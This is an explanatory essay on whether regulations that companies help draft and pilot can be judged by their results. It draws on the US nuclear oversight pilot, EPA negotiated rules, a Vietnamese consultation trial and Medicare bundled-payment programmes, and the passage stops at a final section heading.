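# Can Rules That Companies Help Write and Test Be Judged by the Results?

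## What companies do in co-design, and what counts as evidence about a rule

In co-design, governments let the companies that a rule will bind help make it. Companies may help write the text, try the rule out before it applies to everyone, or supply the figures officials use to judge it. Co-design is common in health care, food inspection, finance and pollution control. It is now used in artificial intelligence too, where laws build on safety policies that developers wrote for themselves. Its appeal is that companies know their own operations better than officials do. But it also creates a problem of evidence, because a regulator that later defends the rule tends to cite the results of the trial, and those results come from companies that helped make the rule and had a stake in how the trial turned out.

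American nuclear power is a well-documented case. In 1998 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, proposed a new system of safety oversight. The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants, drew on the proposal. For six months from June 1999, the NRC tried the new system on 13 reactors at nine sites. The companies collected and reported safety data voluntarily, according to the NRC's *Pilot Program*. In February 2000 the staff cited the results when they asked the commissioners to extend the system to every power reactor, and it took effect nationwide in April.

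### Drafting, joining and measuring

A pilot is a limited trial of a rule before it applies to everyone. A company can help draft the rule, take part in the pilot, and measure the outcome. The nuclear companies did all three, and each role posed a different risk to the reliability of the evidence.

Companies that help draft a rule can affect which rule gets tested. The NRC's staff first planned to score each inspection finding and add up the scores. NEI proposed relying instead on measurable indicators of plant performance, with thresholds to show when a company could deal with a problem alone and when the regulator should step in. William Travers (1999), the head of the NRC's staff, told the commissioners in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* that the staff then worked out a single design, which kept the indicators and thresholds and backed them with inspections.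 The commissioners had also disliked the scoring, so the industry was not the only influence. Still, only one design was tested. A pilot like this can compare the new rule with the old one, but it can't show how a stricter or simply different rule would have done.

When companies volunteer for a pilot, their results may not represent those of other companies. The staff chose sites, as far as they could, from companies that had volunteered or had sat on NEI's task group on the new system. NEI made the first contact with each candidate, and all of them agreed to take part. Travers (1999), in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-Up to SECY-99-007)*, also reports that the staff did not consider plants in long shutdowns caused by poor performance. Within those limits, they looked for variety in reactor type, age and past inspection ratings, and one site, Quad Cities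 in Illinois, had middling ratings. But companies that volunteer may be those that find the rule easy to follow, and a company that knows it is in a trial may behave better or worse than it otherwise would.

Measurement can go wrong even with a perfect choice of sites. The companies calculated the new system's indicators themselves, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns or the share of time that safety equipment was out of service. According to the NRC's *Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2000), the definitions came from a guideline that NEI published. Travers (2000), in *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program*, reported that most of the errors in the companies' figures were minor, but that at some plants they were substantial and went on for some time. The figures improved as the pilot progressed, but the guideline kept changing, and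 its indicator for leaks from the containment building was dropped. The industry still has a say in what the NRC counts. NEI (2026) argued for retiring the indicator for emergency shutdowns with complications, partly on the ground that it duplicates other oversight.

A company can be involved in one of the three parts without the others. A regulator can take the company's advice on drafting, choose the pilot sites at random and have its own inspectors do the measuring.

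### Consultation, self-regulation, co-regulation and sandboxes

Several other arrangements involve companies in making rules, and people often confuse them with co-design. In consultation, the regulator writes the rule and asks for opinions. The NRC also consulted, taking comments on its design for 30 days in early 1999. It received 28 responses, including 19 from companies that ran nuclear plants and one from a member of the public. Consultation can produce good ideas, but it cannot show how outcomes have changed or whether another approach would have worked better, according to *Smarter regulation through experiments* (2025), the NSW Productivity and Equality Commission's guide for regulators in the Australian state of New South Wales.

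Self-regulation does not involve the state. US nuclear utilities, for example, regulate themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to set standards for their plants and inspect them.

In co-regulation, a public authority sets the aim and a body outside government works out the detail. The Canadian Centre for Regulatory Innovation's *Regulators' Experimentation Toolkit* describes one such case, open banking in Britain. The competition authority created a separate organisation, Open Banking Limited, to develop a common standard with the banks and others so that customers could share their account data safely with other firms. Co-regulation often includes co-design, but co-regulation refers to who looks after the rule, while co-design refers to who helped write and test it.

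In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes particular rules, for a limited time and under supervision, so that companies can test new products on real customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a well-known sandbox in which financial firms can test for up to six months. Sandboxes usually test the product, so although the regulator may also learn something about its rules, a successful product test is weak evidence that a rule works.

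### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a group of plants had ten safety incidents in the year before a new rule and six in the year after. If better equipment would have reduced the number to seven even without the rule, the rule prevented one incident rather than four. The seven is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same plants without the rule. Nobody can observe it, because a plant cannot go through the same year both with and without the rule, so every method of judging a rule has to estimate it.

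The simplest method is to compare results before and after a change, assuming that nothing else changed. The New South Wales guide calls this the most common form of regulatory experiment and warns that outside events can distort the comparison. The nuclear oversight system is an example. On March 25, 2026, the NRC voted for a leaner version of it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the vote and related changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%, and it points to clear evidence that plants had performed better since the system began in 2000. But Travers had told the commissioners in January 1999 that performance had already been improving for ten years under the old system, so some of the later gain would probably have come anyway. How much would have come anyway matters for the decision, because cutting inspections may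 reverse some of the improvement if they helped produce it.

Statisticians say a result has internal validity if the rule caused the measured effect among the companies studied, and external validity if the same effect would appear among companies and in conditions that nobody studied. A careful trial at three well-run plants might establish exactly what a rule did there without showing what it would do at a badly run one.

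Random assignment is the strongest protection for internal validity because chance, rather than the company or the regulator, decides who comes under the rule. If a regulator takes 40 companies and flips a coin for each, the two groups will tend to be alike in size, management, age of equipment, goodwill and other respects. The companies outside the rule serve as the counterfactual, so any large difference that later appears between the groups is probably due to the rule. With few companies, the groups can easily differ by chance.

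Random assignment does less for external validity, which is whether a result holds beyond the companies studied. *Learning from Regulatory Experience* (2017), a set of recommendations from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, gives an example. An agency wants to know whether companies should enrol workers in a retirement savings plan unless they opt out. It asks some large employers to assign their workers at random either to automatic enrolment or to a plan they must choose to join. The comparison between the two groups is sound, but the employers volunteered, and ACUS warns that companies that adopt a practice voluntarily may differ from those a mandatory rule would cover. It adds that companies that know they are in a randomised study may act strategically and skew the results.

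Few regulators get that far. In *Regulatory experimentation as a tool to generate learning processes and govern innovation*, Bischoff, von der Leyen and colleagues (2020) examined 26 regulatory experiments from around the world. Mixed groups, which could include regulators, companies, researchers and campaigners, had jointly developed 17 of them. The organisers had defined treatment and control groups in advance in only three, which tested vaccination incentives in India and basic income in Finland and Ontario. All three studied private individuals, not regulated companies. Joint design was far more common than a planned comparison among these cases, but Bischoff and colleagues picked them for variety, so the proportions are no guide to regulation at large.

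### Four questions for a pilot

A regulator can ask four things of a pilot, and they get harder as they go:

1. Can companies and inspectors carry the rule out?
2. What does it cost?
3. Does it work for the companies that tried it?
4. Would it work for everyone?

A regulator can learn whether inspectors are able to follow a procedure by watching them try, without a counterfactual. Volunteers suit this test because they will put up with a half-finished procedure and report its faults, and if even they cannot manage it, the regulator has learnt a good deal. Estimating cost requires a comparison with the old rule. The companies hold many of the figures, which in the first months include one-off training. Internal validity is enough to show that the rule works for those who tried it, but showing that it would work for everyone also requires external validity, since that question largely concerns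 companies that were never in the pilot. One pilot can therefore settle whether a rule is feasible while providing almost no evidence of its effect across an industry.

The NRC set the criteria for its nuclear pilot before the pilot began, and appointed a panel to apply them. The 13 members were six NRC managers, a state official, a campaigner from the Union of Concerned Scientists (an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry) and five people from the industry, four of whom worked for companies with plants in the pilot. Gillespie passed on the panel's final report in *Comments on Revised Reactor Oversight Process*. The panel had plenty of evidence on feasibility, and found four criteria unmet: companies' data contained too many errors, some inspection procedures were unclear, some assessments of safety findings ran late, and the public could not see the results in time. Pilots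 are good at producing useful findings like these, and the panel thought the NRC could fix the faults.

The panel could not reach a conclusion about the resources the new system would require. The NRC had hoped to show that it needed fewer inspection hours, but the comparison involved too many variables. The system had also changed so much during the trial that nobody could tell what burden it would place on companies.

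The panel did find that the system gave an adequate picture of a plant's safety. It had asked NRC staff, the public and the industry for examples of serious problems that the system failed to take into account, and it judged none grave enough to stop the rollout. But the trial lasted six months and excluded the worst performers, so there were few serious problems for the system to miss. According to Travers, the NRC sent in extra inspectors only twice, each time over a single finding at the mildest level of concern, and it had not finished writing the procedures for serious events and long shutdowns. The panel itself concluded that the NRC would have to use the system across the industry to gather the data needed to judge its effectiveness.

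So the NRC extended the system largely because it had judged the system feasible, and left the harder questions for later. From April 2000 almost every operating reactor came under the new system, so no comparable group remained under the old one for estimating what would have happened without the change.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had not been in the pilot, found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. GAO (2004), the auditing office of Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. Until then, NRC inspectors had graded every aspect of the plant's performance green, the best colour, according to a statement at a U.S. House hearing. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) counted Davis-Besse as the new system's worst failure. It contrasted this with the Palo Verde plant,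 where the system gave early warnings and kept giving them until the owner reversed the plant's decline.

Davis-Besse exposes a gap in the pilot, which did not try the new system on any plant in hidden decline. Some of the NRC's regional staff had seen the gap. In a survey at the end of the trial, they disagreed about whether the system would detect declining safety before safety margins had shrunk. Travers attributed their doubts partly to a lack of experience with problem plants and expected them to fade with time. Davis-Besse does not prove that the old system would have done better, because the lid had been corroding for several years and the old system may have missed the early stages too.

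## Does helping to write a rule make companies more likely to obey it?

The argument for letting companies help write a rule has four steps. Companies know things that the regulator doesn't, such as what a safeguard costs or where it gets in the way of the work. Drafting the rule together brings out that knowledge. The rule then fits real workplaces better, and companies are more willing to obey it because they helped write it. The argument can fail at any step. The last step also affects how a regulator should interpret a pilot, because if taking part in the drafting changes behaviour by itself, results from companies that drafted a rule will not carry over to companies that did not.

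### What companies know and whether they share it

Much of the evidence on the early steps comes from negotiated rulemaking, a procedure that US federal agencies have used since the 1980s. The agency forms a committee of companies, campaign groups and state officials, who try to agree on a text before the agency publishes it for comment in the usual way. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports on interviews that Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin held with over 100 people who had negotiated eight rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For comparison, they also interviewed people who had taken part in six similar rules that the EPA wrote in the ordinary way.

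Companies did enter the negotiations better informed. When interviewers asked what information people had needed, 70% of the answers from business were that they already had it all, compared with 36% of the EPA's answers and none from environmental groups. Some 62% of the negotiators also said they had learned about technical matters, the issues or other parties' positions, compared with 17% of those involved in ordinary rules. The negotiators credited other participants for this learning far more often than they credited the EPA.

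But where information was missing, 31% of the explanations were that somebody had it and did not share it. A company that expects a safeguard to be expensive has a strong reason to tell the regulator, while a company that knows it would be cheap may prefer to keep quiet. Drafting rules with companies is therefore likely to reveal more of the objections to a rule than of the reasons to tighten it.

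It is harder to show that the resulting rules fit better. The negotiators were more satisfied with their rules than people in ordinary rulemaking were with theirs, but satisfaction partly followed self-interest, and a company may well be pleased with a rule because it is lenient. For each extra point participants gave a rule for benefiting their own organisation, their rating of the whole process rose by 0.3 points on an 11-point scale. Freeman and Langbein point out that self-interest accounts for only part of the difference in satisfaction, and that Kerwin and Langbein never claimed the rules were objectively better.

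### A randomised trial in Vietnam

*Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* reports the best test of whether companies obey a rule they were consulted on. Malesky and Taussig ran the two-year trial with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the government. The rule was a draft labour ministry regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. The researchers found 2,635 companies in the relevant industries in northern Vietnam, and 1,200 agreed to take part. They randomly assigned these companies to three groups, keeping the groups similar in company size, industry and the sex of the chief executive.

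| Group | What the company received | Companies at the start | Companies at the second visit | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A video about the Chamber's general work | 388 | 265 | 36% |
| Information | The draft, a summary of 11 key clauses and a video explaining them | 295 | 205 | 35% |
| Participation | The same, plus questions on the cost and quality of each clause and how to improve it | 517 | 360 | 40% |

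About 13 months later, experienced chemical safety auditors visited the companies still in the trial. The auditors did not know what the trial was testing or how it was designed, and the Chamber presented the visit as free advice. Roughly four in ten companies would not let them onto the factory floor. The auditors rated the other factories on each of the ten clauses kept in the final regulation, and a company's score was the share of relevant clauses it met. Companies that refused entry scored zero.

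Companies in the participation group were about nine percentage points more likely than those in the control group to let the auditors in. After adjusting for size, industry and location, Malesky and Taussig estimated that the participation group's compliance was 5.5 points higher than the control group's 35.4%. The information group did no better than the control group on either measure.

The result depends heavily on the zero scores given to companies that refused entry. Nine more companies in every hundred let the auditors in, and companies that did so met 61% of the relevant clauses on average. The extra entries alone would add five to six points to the group's average, which is the whole gain. Malesky and Taussig reply that companies that refused probably had something to hide, and they tested how much the result depends on that assumption. The gain stays statistically significant if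 those companies met up to 32% of the clauses, about half the rate of companies that let the auditors in. The estimated gain disappears if they met about 60%. Among similar companies that the auditors had inspected, the gain was again about five points, but with only 162 companies it could easily have been chance. The researchers' preregistered plan also did not list access as a measure of compliance. The trial is good evidence that consulted companies were more open to auditors, but weaker evidence that their factories were safer.

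Malesky and Taussig attribute the result to legitimacy. They argue that a company the government consults comes to see it as a proper authority on the matter, and follows the rule more out of obligation than fear. The share of companies agreeing that officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them rose by 24 percentage points in the participation group and by 17 in the others.

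The ministry changed the draft rule in companies' favour, but this can't easily explain the difference in compliance between the three groups, because they all faced the same final text. The ministry cut the no-welding zone around a chemical store from 20 metres to 15, for example, and let companies install a water tap instead of a washing basin. Changes like these would raise compliance whether they made the rule more sensible or simply weaker. Only 28% of the participation group made comments specific enough to be useful to the ministry, and the estimated effect of participation grew when the researchers left out those companies and similar ones in the other groups. Companies' compliance therefore seems to have depended more on being consulted than on having their comments adopted.

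Learning is harder to rule out as an explanation. At the second visit, 58% of the participation group remembered hearing of the draft, against 45% of the information group and 20% of the control group. Answering questions about each clause may have taught managers more than a video did, or convinced them that the government meant to enforce the rule. Malesky and Taussig accept that further trials would be needed to separate these explanations from legitimacy.

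This trial also differs greatly from co-design as the American nuclear industry practised it. The Vietnamese companies commented on a draft once, and the effect was strongest among small and medium-sized ones, which rarely have a say in Vietnamese regulation. Being consulted may add little to the goodwill of a reactor owner whose trade association proposes the rules. Chemical accidents also hurt the company itself, and Malesky and Taussig are unsure that consultation would work as well for pollution or food safety, where other people bear more of the harm.

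### Lawsuits over negotiated rules

Companies in American negotiated rulemaking had a much larger part in the drafting. If people accept rules they helped to write, they should sue over them less, and officials often claimed that they did. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese 1997) reports that federal agencies had completed 35 negotiated rules by the end of 1996, fewer than one in a thousand of all their final rules. Twelve of the 35 came from the EPA, and opponents challenged six of those 12 (50%) in court. They challenged 26% of all EPA rules from 1987 to 1991, and 35% of significant rules under two major laws on air pollution and hazardous waste. The belief that negotiation had cut lawsuits rested on a widely repeated claim that 80% of ordinary EPA rules were challenged in court. Coglianese traced that figure to officials' speeches and found no analysis behind it.

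Negotiation did not save much time either. The EPA's negotiated rules took 1,013 days on average, against 1,108 for a comparison set of ordinary rules, and Coglianese thought differences in measurement could explain the gap.

Philip Harter, an early advocate of negotiated rulemaking, disputed both findings. According to Freeman and Langbein, Harter argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and counted an abandoned negotiation as a finished one, and that the true saving was about 32%. On lawsuits, Harter argued that none of the challenged rules matched what the committee had agreed, so the challenges may have been a response to the EPA's own changes. Coglianese (2001) replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that these criticisms lacked support. Kerwin and Langbein found that people sued over negotiated and ordinary rules at about the same rate.

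We can't conclude much from the lawsuit figures because they cover so few rules. If the true rate of challenges to negotiated rules were 35%, six or more out of 12 would still be challenged by chance about one time in five. The EPA also chose which rules to negotiate, and participants described those rules as more complex than ordinary ones, so they might have attracted more lawsuits anyway. But the record does rule out the large drop in lawsuits that officials had claimed.

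Both insiders and outsiders sued over the EPA's rule on cleaner petrol. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, had a seat on the committee that agreed on a text, yet it went to court within ten days of the final rule, objecting to the publication of data about individual refiners. The National Tank Truck Carriers, which represented the companies that deliver fuel, had no seat, and it sued because the rule made its members liable for fuel that failed the standard.

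None of this measures obedience, because a company can sue over a rule and still follow it, or ignore a rule without suing. Satisfaction doesn't measure it either. Freeman and Langbein found that negotiators thought better of their rules than other participants did, which they call a "legitimacy benefit", but nobody in these studies inspected plants for compliance. The Vietnam trial did use auditors, but it tested a much weaker form of participation.

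### Separating the rule from the drafting

Suppose a regulator pilots a chemical storage rule with companies that helped to draft it. Those companies meet 72% of the safety requirements, while similar companies that neither helped to draft the rule nor were subject to it meet 60%. If five points of that 12-point gain come from helping to draft the rule, the regulator should expect a gain of only seven points when it extends the rule to companies that didn't help. The regulator can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from drafting, because every company in the pilot both helped to draft the rule and was subject to it.

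A comparison of four groups could. Chance decides which companies the regulator asks to help with the draft. Then, among those that helped and separately among those that did not, chance decides which come under the rule. The regulator measures the same safety practices in all four groups, including those that the rule does not bind. The results might look like this:

| | Not under the rule | Under the rule |
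|---|---|---|
| Did not help draft | 60% | 67% |
| Helped draft | 62% | 72% |

The rule's effect on companies that had no part in writing it is seven points (top row). Helping to draft the rule adds five points once it applies (right-hand column). Two of those five points appear even without the rule, perhaps because managers learned about the hazards while discussing them.

The bottom row can be misleading. If a regulator ran a trial with only its drafting partners and randomly assigned half of them to the rule, it would find a gain of ten points. That result would be internally valid but three points too high as a forecast for other companies, because the rule works better on companies that helped write it, and random assignment among drafters does not correct for that.

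In these terms, the Vietnam trial covered only the right-hand column. Every company was due to come under the same regulation, so the trial could estimate the effect of adding consultation but not the effect of the regulation itself. The nuclear pilot fell at least partly in the bottom right-hand corner. Even a comparison of all four groups would not show whether the companies' advice improved the text. To find that out, the regulator would also have to test a version written without their advice.

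Using four groups also requires many companies. Measuring how much larger the rule's effect is on drafters than on other companies takes about four times as many companies as measuring an overall difference of the same size equally precisely. Malesky and Taussig started with 1,200 companies to detect a difference of about five points, and many regulated industries have fewer than 50. A regulator with so few companies can still run a simpler test on those that stayed out of the drafting, applying the rule to some and not to others. That gives the top row, which is what the regulator needs to predict how most companies will respond.

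There is little sign in Vietnam that the drafters' goodwill spreads to other companies. The researchers sent a report on the consultation and the government's response to 97 randomly chosen companies in the information group, and those companies were no more likely to comply. Malesky and Taussig (2019), in *How do firms feel about participation by their peers*, tested the idea again with an online survey. Companies that learned that others had taken part thought better of the state's authority to regulate, but no better of the regulation itself. Consulting every company in person would avoid the problem, but Malesky and Taussig consider that too expensive to do for every new rule.

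## Companies that choose to join a pilot

Regulators often rely on volunteers for pilots, even though those companies may already differ from others. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for elderly and disabled people, has a centre that tests new ways to pay hospitals and doctors. Of the 54 programmes the centre launched in a decade, 50 let hospitals and doctors choose whether to take part (Gupta, Martinez and Navathe, 2023, *Selection and Causal Effects in Voluntary Programs*). American regulators also used volunteer companies to test new rules for meat inspection and medical software.

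### What the gap between joiners and others contains

Suppose some companies join a pilot and the rest carry on as before. Four averages matter:

- J₁ is the joiners' result under the rule.
- J₀ is the result the same joiners would have had without it.
- N₀ is the non-joiners' result without the rule.
- N₁ is the result the non-joiners would have had under it.

The regulator sees only J₁ and N₀. The gap between them splits into two parts:

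J₁ − N₀ = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₀ − N₀)

The first bracket is the rule's effect on the joiners. The second is the difference that would have existed between the groups even without the rule, which statisticians call selection bias.

A regulator deciding whether to bind every company needs a different number. If p is the share of companies that joined, the average effect on everyone is a weighted mean of the effects on joiners and on non-joiners:

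p(J₁ − J₀) + (1 − p)(N₁ − N₀)

In a hypothetical industry of 100 plants, 20 volunteer to pilot a new safety rule. The rule lowers their accident rate from 4 per million hours worked to 3. It would have lowered the rate at the other 80 plants from 10 to 9.8. At the end of the pilot, the volunteers' rate is 7 points lower than the other plants' rate, but 6 of those points were there before the rule, so the rule's effect on the volunteers is 1 point. If the regulator bound all 100 plants, the average reduction would be (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.2), or 0.36 points. Comparing volunteers with the other plants therefore overstates the rule's effect on the volunteers, and even a correct estimate of that effect overstates the average effect of a compulsory rule.

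Researchers can estimate J₀ well, for instance by drawing lots among the volunteers and holding some of them back, but even perfect data on the volunteers can't reveal N₁. In this example, the volunteers are only 20 of the 100 plants. The average gain would be 0.2 if the rule did nothing for the other 80, and 1 if it helped them as much as it helped the volunteers. Regulators can find out where in that range the gain lies by drawing lots among all companies, as American regulators have done with shares on the stock market.

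Evaluators often try to remove the difference between joiners and non-joiners that would exist without the rule by comparing changes instead of final results. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the non-joiners' improvement since before the pilot from the joiners' improvement. It works if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. For example, the non-joiners' rate might be 10 both before and during the pilot, while the joiners' rate is 3 during the pilot and would have been 4 without the rule. The rule has then reduced the joiners' rate by 1. If their rate was also 4 before the pilot, the method gives the right answer. If it was 4.6 and already falling, the method gives 1.6. If it was 3.5 and rising, the method gives 0.5. The regulator would see the same final figures in all three cases.

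### Hospitals that had no choice, and then had one

Researchers can rarely observe how companies that decline a rule would have behaved under it. Medicare gave them a chance to do so, partly by accident, when it changed how it paid for hip and knee replacements. *Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened.

Medicare normally pays separately for the hospital stay, the surgeon, the nursing home and the follow-up visits when a patient has an operation. Critics think this encourages unnecessary care. Under the new system, called bundled payment, Medicare set one price for the whole episode, from admission to 90 days after discharge. Providers still sent in their usual claims, but at the end of the year a hospital kept the difference if the claims came to less than the price and, with some limits, paid the difference if they came to more.

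Medicare chose metropolitan areas at random to test bundled payment for joint replacements. After some exclusions, hospitals in 67 areas had to accept it from April 2016, while hospitals in 104 areas stayed on the old system. Tom Price, then a member of Congress, organised a letter from 179 members that called compulsory participation unethical and unauthorised. He later became health secretary, and at the end of 2017 Medicare made the programme voluntary in 33 of the 67 areas, those where joint replacements had been cheapest. Of the 279 hospitals there, 73 stayed in.

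During the compulsory phase, bundled payment cut claims by about $790 per operation, or 3%, mostly because fewer patients were sent to nursing and rehabilitation facilities. Einav and colleagues found no effect on complications, emergency visits or readmissions. Medicare saved nothing, because it had set its prices close to what the old system would have cost.

The compulsory phase also provided a record of how every hospital behaved under the rule, including those that later left, so Einav and colleagues could compare the stayers with the leavers both before and during the programme.

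| Average per operation | Hospitals that stayed | Hospitals that left | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims before the programme | $26,146 | $27,776 | 3% |
| Cut in all claims while compulsory | $791 | $665 | 73% |
| Cut in claims for nursing and rehabilitation facilities | $518 | $176 | 5% |

The first row is evidence of selection on levels, where companies join because they would do well under the rule without changing anything. Stayers had cost about $1,600 less per operation to begin with, so a fixed price was more likely to leave them with a surplus. The other rows are weaker evidence of selection on slopes, where companies join because they can change their behaviour more than others. Stayers had cut nursing and rehabilitation claims almost three times as much as leavers, but the difference in total claims was small and could easily be due to chance.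 After adjusting for each hospital's earlier trend, the differences were smaller and none was statistically significant.

A voluntary pilot would have overstated the savings from bundled payment. If only the 73 stayers had ever tried it, their claims would have been roughly $2,400 lower per operation than the other hospitals', but about two-thirds of that gap existed before the programme. (The estimate is rough because the figures come from different years.) An evaluator who removed the earlier difference would have found the true effect on the stayers, but that effect would still have been a poor guide to the rest. The stayers cut nursing and rehabilitation claims by $518, while the average cut across both groups, weighted for the stayers' 37% share of operations, was about $300. The error for total claims would have been smaller, with a cut of $791 for the stayers and an average of about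 $710.

### Why low-cost hospitals stayed in

Einav and colleagues modelled the hospitals' decision with three quantities. The price Medicare offers per operation is b. The hospital's usual claims under the old system are λ, its level. The amount by which it would cut claims under bundled payment is ω, its slope. A hospital gains from joining if

(b − λ) + ω/2 > 0

The first term is the money the hospital receives even if it changes nothing, and the second is its gain from changing. The second term includes only half of the saving because each additional dollar saved takes more effort than the last, and under the model's assumptions that effort offsets half of the saving.

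In a hypothetical pilot, Medicare offers two hospitals a price of $24,000 per operation. The first usually costs $23,000 and could save only $100. It would gain $1,000 from the price and $50 from the savings, so it joins. The second usually costs $25,000 and could save $1,500. It would lose $1,000 on the price and gain only $750 from the savings, so it stays out. Medicare ends up paying an extra $1,000 per operation to a hospital that barely changes, and it misses the larger savings at the other.

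For society as a whole, Medicare's payments to a hospital are mostly a transfer, but raising taxes to fund them has its own cost, which Einav and colleagues put at 15 cents per dollar. Bringing in the first hospital therefore loses $100 per operation ($50 of net savings minus $150 in tax costs), while bringing in the second would gain $900 ($750 of net savings plus $150 in avoided tax costs). Both the hospital and the public benefit from savings, but higher Medicare payments benefit the hospital and add to the public's tax costs.

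Which of the two motives matters more depends on how much companies differ in each. Among the hospitals that could choose whether to join, usual claims had a standard deviation of about $4,500, while the average saving was only about $250. Medicare adjusted its prices for each hospital's past costs and those of its region, but this removed only about half of the variation in usual claims. The remaining variation was still much larger than the savings, so the decision to join depended mainly on usual claims.

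### What the choice cost, and how to design it better

Einav and colleagues then used the model to estimate what would have happened in 2018 at the hospitals that had a choice if Medicare had dropped the programme, kept it compulsory, or made it voluntary, as it did.

| System | Share of operations under bundled payment | Medicare spending per operation | Gain to society per operation, compared with the old system |
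|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 0% | $25,517 | – |
| Compulsory bundled payment | 100% | $23,659 | $402 |
| Voluntary bundled payment | 39% | $25,055 | $127 |

Making the programme voluntary cost Medicare about $1,400 per operation and gave up more than two-thirds of the gain to society. But a compulsory programme would have saved money mainly because Medicare's prices were by then nearly $2,000 below these hospitals' usual claims, and hospitals would have lost about $1,700 per operation. Only $123 of the $402 gain to society came from hospitals changing how they worked, and the rest came from the lower cost of raising public money.

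The gain from the voluntary version is uncertain. In an earlier draft, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) estimated that the voluntary programme left society worse off than the old system, but in the published article they estimated that it left society modestly better off. In both versions, they found that hospitals' usual level of claims affected the decision to participate far more than their ability to reduce those claims.

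The researchers simulated several voluntary programmes to see whether a better design could have done as well as compulsion. The gain was $91 per operation with a single price for every hospital and $133 with prices like the ones Medicare set (this differs from the $127 in the table because the simulation simplified the prices slightly). Prices that followed each hospital's own predictable costs as closely as possible raised the gain to $150. Another design took the hospital stay out of the bundle and set one uniform price for everything else. Medicare already paid a fixed amount for the stay, so hospitals had little left to save on it, but its cost varied between hospitals and gave those with cheaper stays a reason to join. This design achieved a gain of $130, about as much as Medicare's more complex prices.

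None of these designs came near the $402. Einav and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of the designs. If Medicare pays a hospital less because it has been frugal, that hospital may feel cheated, and others may avoid cutting costs in case Medicare lowers their price next time.

### Hospitals that signed up in advance

Hospitals in the joint replacement programme decided whether to leave after nearly two years under the rule, when they knew their results. Companies usually have to decide whether to join a pilot before trying it. Gupta, Martinez and Navathe studied this kind of decision in an earlier Medicare programme, Bundled Payments for Care Improvement, which hospitals could enter from October 2013. By the end of 2016, about 300 of some 2,500 eligible hospitals had entered for joint replacement.

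In this programme the target price was the hospital's own average spending from 2009 to 2012, adjusted for the national trend and reduced by 2%. A hospital that already spent little got a low target, so hospitals could gain only by improving on their own past. In interviews with Medicare's contractor, more than half of the respondents said the main attraction was the chance to learn, though Gupta and colleagues suspect that some executives may not have wanted to admit it was the money.

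Earlier evaluations had used difference-in-differences, usually after matching joiners with similar hospitals, and had found savings of 3–5%. That was puzzling, because the compulsory programme had saved 2–3% with weaker incentives, and a programme that gave stronger incentives to willing hospitals should have saved clearly more.

Gupta and colleagues needed a reason for joining that was unrelated to how a hospital's spending was about to change, and they used the payment formula. The formula offered the largest potential gains to hospitals with high past spending and many joint replacements, because these could earn more per operation and spread the fixed costs of joining over more patients. The researchers compared hospitals that had high potential gains with the rest, whether or not they joined. If spending fell more in the high-gain group, and more of that group had joined, then the extra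 fall divided by the extra share of joiners gives the effect on the hospitals that joined because of the money. Economists call this an instrumental variable. The method assumes that spending in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. To check this, the researchers looked at earlier trends. They also tested whether their measure for joint replacement predicted changes in spending on other treatments in the programme, and found that it did not.

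The findings changed between versions of the paper. In the first, from May 2023, joining cut spending by an estimated 11% among hospitals that joined because of the money, while difference-in-differences gave an estimate of 3%. The researchers' explanation was that, without the programme, joiners' spending would have fallen by about 7 percentage points less than other hospitals' spending, so difference-in-differences understated the programme's effect. They found no sign that hospitals with more to gain from the rule were more likely to join, and estimated savings of 10% for joiners and 13% if every hospital had taken part.

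The latest version, which Gupta (2025) dates to October 2024, has a new title. *Inducing Participation and Performance Using Financial Incentives* reports that the hospitals that joined for the money saved more than the average participant because they cut services more aggressively. These hospitals were disproportionately for-profit, although participants as a whole were disproportionately non-profit. Favourable earlier trends and changes in the mix of patients do not explain the savings. The quality of care got somewhat worse at these hospitals. The first version had found a large rise in repeat operations, which Medicare was not monitoring, and no change in the measures that it was.

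According to the latest findings, the result of a voluntary pilot depends partly on how the regulator recruits. Hospitals that join for money respond differently from hospitals that join to learn, so a larger reward would change both the number of volunteers and the measured effect of the rule. A regulator that paid companies to join a pilot and then made the rule compulsory without payment should not expect the same result.

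Some evidence suggests that selection matters less than this. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Study Finds No Spending Difference Between Voluntary, Mandated Bundled Payment Programs* (2021) describes research in the medical journal *JAMA*, led by Joshua Liao, which found no difference in spending between hospitals in voluntary and mandatory programmes. But if the volunteers were on a worse path to begin with, as Gupta and colleagues first estimated, the voluntary programme could have had a larger effect and still ended with the same spending. The two programmes also used different price formulas, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of letting hospitals choose.

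Judging by these hospitals, an evaluator probably could not solve the problem by comparing volunteers with non-volunteers of the same size and type. In the first version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues included many hospital characteristics in their model, but it explained only about 30% of the variation in how spending would have changed without the programme. Einav and colleagues found that hospital characteristics and location explained only a quarter of the variation in hospitals' usual claims, and an even smaller share of the variation in how much they saved. Most of the differences between hospitals, and perhaps most of their reasons for joining, did not show up in the data that a regulator would normally hold.

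### When volunteers make a rule look too good or too bad

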